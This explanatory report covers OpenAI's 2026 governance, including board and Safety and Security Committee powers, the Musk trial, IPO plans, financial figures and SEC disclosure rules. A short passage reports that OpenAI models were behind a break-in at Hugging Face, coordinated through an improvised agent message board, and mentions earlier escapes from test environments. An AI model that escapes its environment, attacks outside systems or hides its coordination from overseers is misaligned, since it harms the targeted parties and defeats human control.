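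1. The OpenAI Foundation's board appoints the directors of OpenAI Group. Nobody else has this power, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).
2. Those directors can dismiss the chief executive, as they can at other Delaware companies. They could dismiss Brockman too, although Altman, as his boss, would normally do it.
3. If the directors refuse to act, the Foundation's board can remove them and appoint others.
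4. Shareholders can also remove directors with a two-thirds vote, but no more than a third of the board in any 12 months, according to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025). The Foundation would choose the replacements.

Altman sits on both boards, but Brockman has no seat on either.

The third step is much weaker than it looks because nearly the same people sit on both boards. In July OpenAI added David Vélez and Robin Vince to both. If nobody else has joined or left since the end of 2025, OpenAI Group has nine directors, and the Foundation has the same nine plus Zico Kolter, who chairs its Safety and Security Committee. If five of the nine wanted to keep Altman and four wanted to remove him, he would stay. The four could try again on the Foundation's board, but even if Kolter joined them, the vote would only be tied five to five.

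One more director who sat only on the Foundation's board could break the tie. The commitments required OpenAI to have a second such director by late October 2026. Not For Private Gain (2026) noted in a compliance review that OpenAI had not named one by September. The Foundation later announced that Paul Christiano would join Kolter's committee, which consists of board members, so he may now fill that role.

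Not For Private Gain is a campaign by advocacy groups that opposed the restructuring, so its judgments tend to be one-sided, but it cites court transcripts and signed agreements for most of its facts. It also pointed out that Vélez and Vince both run companies that are large OpenAI customers. OpenAI's directors themselves decide whether a fellow director counts as independent.

Shareholders would find it hard to remove a director against the Foundation's wishes. The Foundation held a 26% stake after the restructuring, so if it opposed a removal and every share carried one vote, about nine-tenths of the remaining shares would have to vote in favor. Even so, the advocates worry that investors could target directors who seemed too devoted to the mission.

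The attorneys general cannot dismiss anyone directly. The agreement that the California Attorney General (2025) signed gives the office 21 days' notice before the Foundation consents to a change of control, a new mission for the company, weaker Foundation rights or a move out of the state. This notice requirement does not cover moving safety staff under the head of research. But senior OpenAI Group executives must be available to meet the office every quarter, so its lawyers had several chances in 2026 to ask about the reorganizations. Their discussions are not public.

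### What the Safety and Security Committee can stop

The committee can order OpenAI to reduce a risk or halt a model's release, even when the model is below the company's own danger thresholds. Executives therefore cannot defeat an objection by showing that they followed their written policy. The California agreement also provided for a contract, which is not public, giving the committee "an effective approval right" over OpenAI Group's actions on safety and security.

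Kolter can attend every meeting of OpenAI Group's board and its committees, and he receives the same information as its directors. Those directors must consider only OpenAI's mission when they decide safety and security questions, but they can also consider shareholders' profits when they decide anything else.

It is unclear how this rule applies to the summer's changes. OpenAI described the change to the Preparedness team partly as streamlining before the IPO. If the directors had made that decision and it counted as a safety matter, the rule would have barred them from considering the IPO's success. But the rule covers directors, and executives appear to have made the change. The advocates want OpenAI to explain how broadly it interprets "safety and security", which it has not done publicly.

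Outside experts disagreed from the start about how much these powers would matter. Robert Bartlett, a law professor at Stanford, told LAist that under the deal the committee was meant to have a "pretty active role." Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was illusory because there was no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the business.

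Kolter gave some evidence in May 2026, when he testified that the committee had twice formally asked OpenAI to delay models. He said its requests for information had, in practice, delayed a model on many other occasions, and he reported no pushback from the company. So Weissman's claim was too strong, at least by the time of the trial, but Kolter didn't say which models were involved or how long OpenAI held them back. A week's delay for paperwork would be much weaker evidence of independence than a three-month delay that lost OpenAI a lead over Anthropic.

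The committee's capacity is a bigger worry than its legal authority. Its members are part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public sign that the Foundation employed anyone to help them oversee the business. The Foundation had hired people to give away money, but as of September it had no chief executive. Such a committee depends on what OpenAI's staff choose to tell it, and the staff themselves were slow to understand the Hugging Face attack. Agents had been using an improvised message board since 12 May, and OpenAI took about a week to realize that its models were behind the attack.

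### Whether the board acted in the 2026 changes

None of the reporting shows the board ordering, blocking or reversing any of the year's reorganizations. Executives announced them: Altman in March, Simo in April, Brockman in May and Chen in July. Directors may well have discussed the largest changes in private, and someone very likely told them that Simo was going on leave. Boards usually let a chief executive choose the people below him, so silence about Dresser or Malone means little.

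The July safety change is different because it affected work that the Foundation has a specific duty to oversee. OpenAI has said that Kolter's committee is overseeing its investigation into the Hugging Face break-in, but not whether the committee reviewed the decision to put safety under Glaese or whether anyone had told its members about earlier escapes from test environments. The agreements give the Delaware attorney general advance notice of "significant changes in corporate governance", but that phrase probably refers to boards and charters more than to reporting lines.

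OpenAI Group must also publish a report on its progress toward the mission at least once a year. The first was due around the end of October 2026. Not For Private Gain wanted it to include details of the committee's staff and when the committee had used its powers, which would make the board's role in a year like 2026 much easier to judge.

### What the Musk trial added

Most of what outsiders know about the committee's work comes from Elon Musk's lawsuit, because witnesses had to answer questions under oath. Kolter's account of the two delays is in the transcript for 12 May. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that OpenAI Group was the part of the organization that "does AI research and ensures safety", and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". He was answering a question about whether the Foundation had its own safety researchers, so he may not have meant that it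 had no oversight role. The description was still odd, because a committee of a board he chairs can halt a model.

The case also revealed old doubts about concentrated power. According to Field, when Brockman and Sutskever questioned Altman's motives in the early messages, they also discussed control of AGI and said they did not want a dictatorship. In 2026 Brockman is one of the two people with the most control over the company.

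The court dismissed the suit in May, so OpenAI kept the October 2025 structure and its commitments and could continue preparing to sell shares.

### The timetable and the accounts

OpenAI announced its confidential filing on 8 June because it expected the news to leak, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Confidential IPO Filing Joins Race for Largest Public Listing Ever* (2026). It had not yet decided when to list, according to Telecompaper's *OpenAI submits confidential filing for IPO*. In August Friar told staff that OpenAI would be a public company in 2027, or sooner if it kept growing fast. She argued that the listing was just "another fundraise" and that the $122 billion OpenAI had raised in March let it choose when to list, according to Dina's *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says* (2026). Altman said in September that listing in 2026 would be ill-advised. On 8 December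 Brockman again called 2027 the most likely year.

Anthropic went ahead with its IPO in November, raising $81 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion in the largest IPO in history, according to *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026).

OpenAI's own figures had become less attractive by then:

| Measure | Figure | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Spending in 2025 | $34 billion | Revenue of $13 billion |
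| Annualized revenue, end of November 2026 | About $50 billion | Flat for two months; nearly 20% below the internal outlook |
| Operating loss, latest reported quarter | $13.5 billion | Nearly 24 times Anthropic's |
| Expected cash burn in 2026 | $45 billion | $25 billion planned in February |
| Current funding round | About $11 billion raised | Target of $20 billion |

*OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* (Stan, 2026) gives the 2025 figures. *OpenAI struggles to raise US$ 20 billion and postpones IPO* (Radar Digital, 2026) gives the funding total and the comparison of losses. The Wall Street Journal and The Information first reported the rest, which appears in Lichtenberg's and Landymore's articles.

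These numbers complicate Friar's point about flexibility. At $45 billion a year, $122 billion would last less than three years even if OpenAI had received it all and not yet spent any, and the company expects its computing costs to rise. It is seeking a valuation of $1.25 trillion in the current round, up from $852 billion in the spring. If private investors won't pay that, a listing becomes more useful for raising money but harder to sell to investors.

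Annualized revenue grew 50% between the second and third quarters before it stalled, and annualized revenue from business customers doubled in the third quarter. The Wall Street Journal blamed the stall on a lukewarm reception for GPT-6.2, which OpenAI released in mid-November. But the model had been out for only about two weeks, which can't explain much of a two-month plateau, so something else probably contributed. Landymore reported that existing customers had not been increasing their spending.

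On 3 December, the day the Journal's story appeared, Brockman told staff that the company's "north star" would be "time-discounted revenue", meaning that money expected soon counts for more than money expected later. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI makes revenue its 'north star' ahead of its planned IPO* that Brockman wanted employees to consider a project's effect on revenue before starting it and to plan six months ahead instead of two years. He made exceptions for long-term bets such as drug development and for staying at the frontier of reasoning models.

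The memo makes the legal rule on safety more important, because delaying a model for a month to test it reduces revenue in the period Brockman told people to care about. Kolter's committee must ignore that loss, but the product managers who decide whether to raise a concern in the first place have just been told to consider revenue in their ordinary work.

### What a listing would make public

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has had access to OpenAI's draft documents since June. OpenAI must publish them at least 15 days before it begins its roadshow, the series of meetings at which a company pitches its shares to investors. The main document is a prospectus, and SEC rules prescribe much of its content. OpenAI is far too large to use the shorter version available to companies with revenue under about $1.2 billion.

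| Subject | What the prospectus must contain | What readers might learn |
|---|---|---|
| Executives | Names, positions and five years of work history for directors and executive officers | Which people OpenAI formally treats as running the company |
| Pay | Last year's pay, including share awards, for the chief executive, the finance chief and the three other best-paid executive officers, plus up to two who left during the year | Possibly the pay of two people from among Simo, Lightcap and Dresser |
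| Ownership | Shares held by each director, each executive in the pay table and anyone with more than 5% | Altman's stake, and perhaps Brockman's |
| Related-party dealings | Transactions above $120,000 in which a director, executive officer, large shareholder or close relative has a material interest, going back about three years | OpenAI's business with companies its leaders have invested in |
| Risks | The main things that could make the investment go wrong | How OpenAI itself describes its turnover, safety incidents and dependence on a few people |

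The pay entry assumes that OpenAI lists after finishing its 2026 accounts, so the table would cover 2026. The SEC began reviewing its executive pay rules in 2025, so some of these requirements could change before OpenAI lists.

Brockman might not appear in the pay table. The rules rank executives by what they received during the year, including new share awards, so a founder who got most of his shares long ago can rank below a newly hired sales chief. If he were left out, the prospectus would list his stake separately only if he owned more than 5%. The rule on related-party dealings would apply to him either way, because he is an executive officer. That rule is the most useful one for examining financial ties between him and Altman, but it covers only deals to which OpenAI is a party, so the prospectus would not have to disclose a private investment the two men made together in a company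 with no connection to OpenAI.

Audited accounts would also replace the run rates that OpenAI's leaders quote. Friar said on 3 December that advertising had reached an annualized $3 billion. Lichtenberg explained that this figure was the $8.2 million advertisers spent on Cyber Monday, one of the busiest shopping days of the year, multiplied by 365. Friar warned that it would take time to reach that level steadily. A quarterly report would show what advertisers had paid over three months.

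After the listing, Altman and Friar would have to personally certify the company's regular financial reports. Certifying a report they knew was misleading could be a crime. Directors and executive officers would generally have to disclose trades in OpenAI shares within two business days, so employees and investors would quickly find out if Brockman started selling.

### What new shareholders could and could not control

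The Foundation has the sole right to appoint OpenAI Group's directors, through a special class of stock, so members of the public who bought shares would not get to choose them. OpenAI Group also generally needs the Foundation's written approval before creating new shares that vote in board elections. The advocates asked OpenAI to confirm that these arrangements, and the safety committee's contract, would survive the IPO. Nothing in the California agreement makes them expire at a listing, but the Foundation's board can give up the special stock, and most of its members also sit on the board of OpenAI Group, which wants to attract investors. The Foundation would have to give California 21 days' notice before consenting to a charter change that took away its sole right to appoint directors.

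Stock exchanges normally require a majority of independent directors. They exempt companies in which one holder has more than half the votes for the board, and OpenAI would probably qualify because of the Foundation. But OpenAI's agreement with California imposes most of the same requirements, namely an independent majority and independent committees for audit, pay and nominations.

A listing would make one kind of lawsuit much easier to bring. Delaware lets shareholders sue the directors of a public benefit corporation for failing to balance profit against the public purpose, but the people suing must own at least 2% of the shares, worth about $17 billion at a valuation of $852 billion. Once a company is listed, shares worth $2 million are enough. A pension fund or a few wealthy employees could meet that test, and they might sue OpenAI's directors for neglecting either its mission or profit.

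### How a listed OpenAI would have reported Dresser's exit

US companies report the departure of top executives on Form 8-K, usually within four business days. The rule covers the chief executive, the president, the heads of finance, accounting and operations, and anyone in the company's most recent pay table. It does not list chief revenue officers by title.

Dresser might have qualified in two ways. She had taken over most of Lightcap's work as chief operating officer in April, so OpenAI's lawyers could have concluded that she was in effect the head of operations. She could also have been in the 2025 pay table, despite joining only that December, if OpenAI gave her a large share award when it hired her. If neither applied, the company would not have had to file anything about her.

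Assuming that it did, if she had given notice on Thursday 13 August, the day OpenAI announced her exit, the four business days would have ended on Wednesday 19 August. But Brockman's reported phone call may have come earlier. If the call reflected a firm decision and took place on Monday 3 August, for example, the deadline would have been Friday 7 August, six days before the public announcement. If it was only a warning or the start of a negotiation, the four days would not yet have begun.

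The filing would have had to disclose her departure and its date, but not the reason. OpenAI could have left out Brockman's phone call and his praise, quoted by Axios, for her work during "a formative period for the business". But it would have risked a fraud case if it had misled investors by describing a dismissal as her own decision.

The rules would have added the most information about pay. If OpenAI had agreed to a significant severance payment, or let Dresser keep shares she would otherwise have lost, it would have had to describe the terms. A filing could therefore have shown whether OpenAI compensated her for any pay she forfeited by leaving within a year. The next year's pay table might have given the total.

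The company would not have had to report Rajic's appointment on the same form, because the list of appointments that require a filing is shorter and also leaves out sales chiefs. It would surely have announced the appointment anyway.

Most of the year's reorganizations would not have triggered a filing. Lightcap's move in April would have, since he stopped being chief operating officer, and Simo's exit in July probably would have, because she was likely among the best-paid executives. The SEC has no special form for merging product teams, moving safety under research or breaking up a robotics group. OpenAI would have to mention such changes in its regular reports only if they mattered enough to investors. People would still have learned about them mainly from journalists with sources inside the company.

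### How unusual the departures were

Companies commonly change their leaders on the way to an IPO. Kaplan, Sensoy and Strömberg's *Should Investors Bet on the Jockey or the Horse?* (2009) followed 50 venture-backed companies from their early business plans until after they went public. The companies mostly stayed in the same line of business but had substantial turnover among their managers. This suggests that the business investors paid for can survive the loss of much of its management team.

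Noam Wasserman studied 212 American startups for *The Founder's Dilemma* (2008) and found that half the founders were no longer chief executive when their companies were three years old. Fewer than a quarter led their companies' IPOs. Investors often wanted someone with more experience running a large organization.

OpenAI began 2026 on a version of that path, with Simo and Dresser, both former chief executives, running much of the business. By the end of August, a co-founder had taken over most of what they ran. Companies usually replace executives before an IPO to bring in experienced managers, so the comparison with other companies is less reassuring than it might be. Rajic's appointment fits the usual pattern, but only for sales.

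Neither study measures how close together executives leave, which is what Field's IPO specialists found unusual about OpenAI. The delay to 2027 should make the clustered departures less of a problem, since investors can judge the new team on more than its first few weeks. If OpenAI lists in mid-2027, Rajic will have run sales for about ten months, longer than Dresser did.
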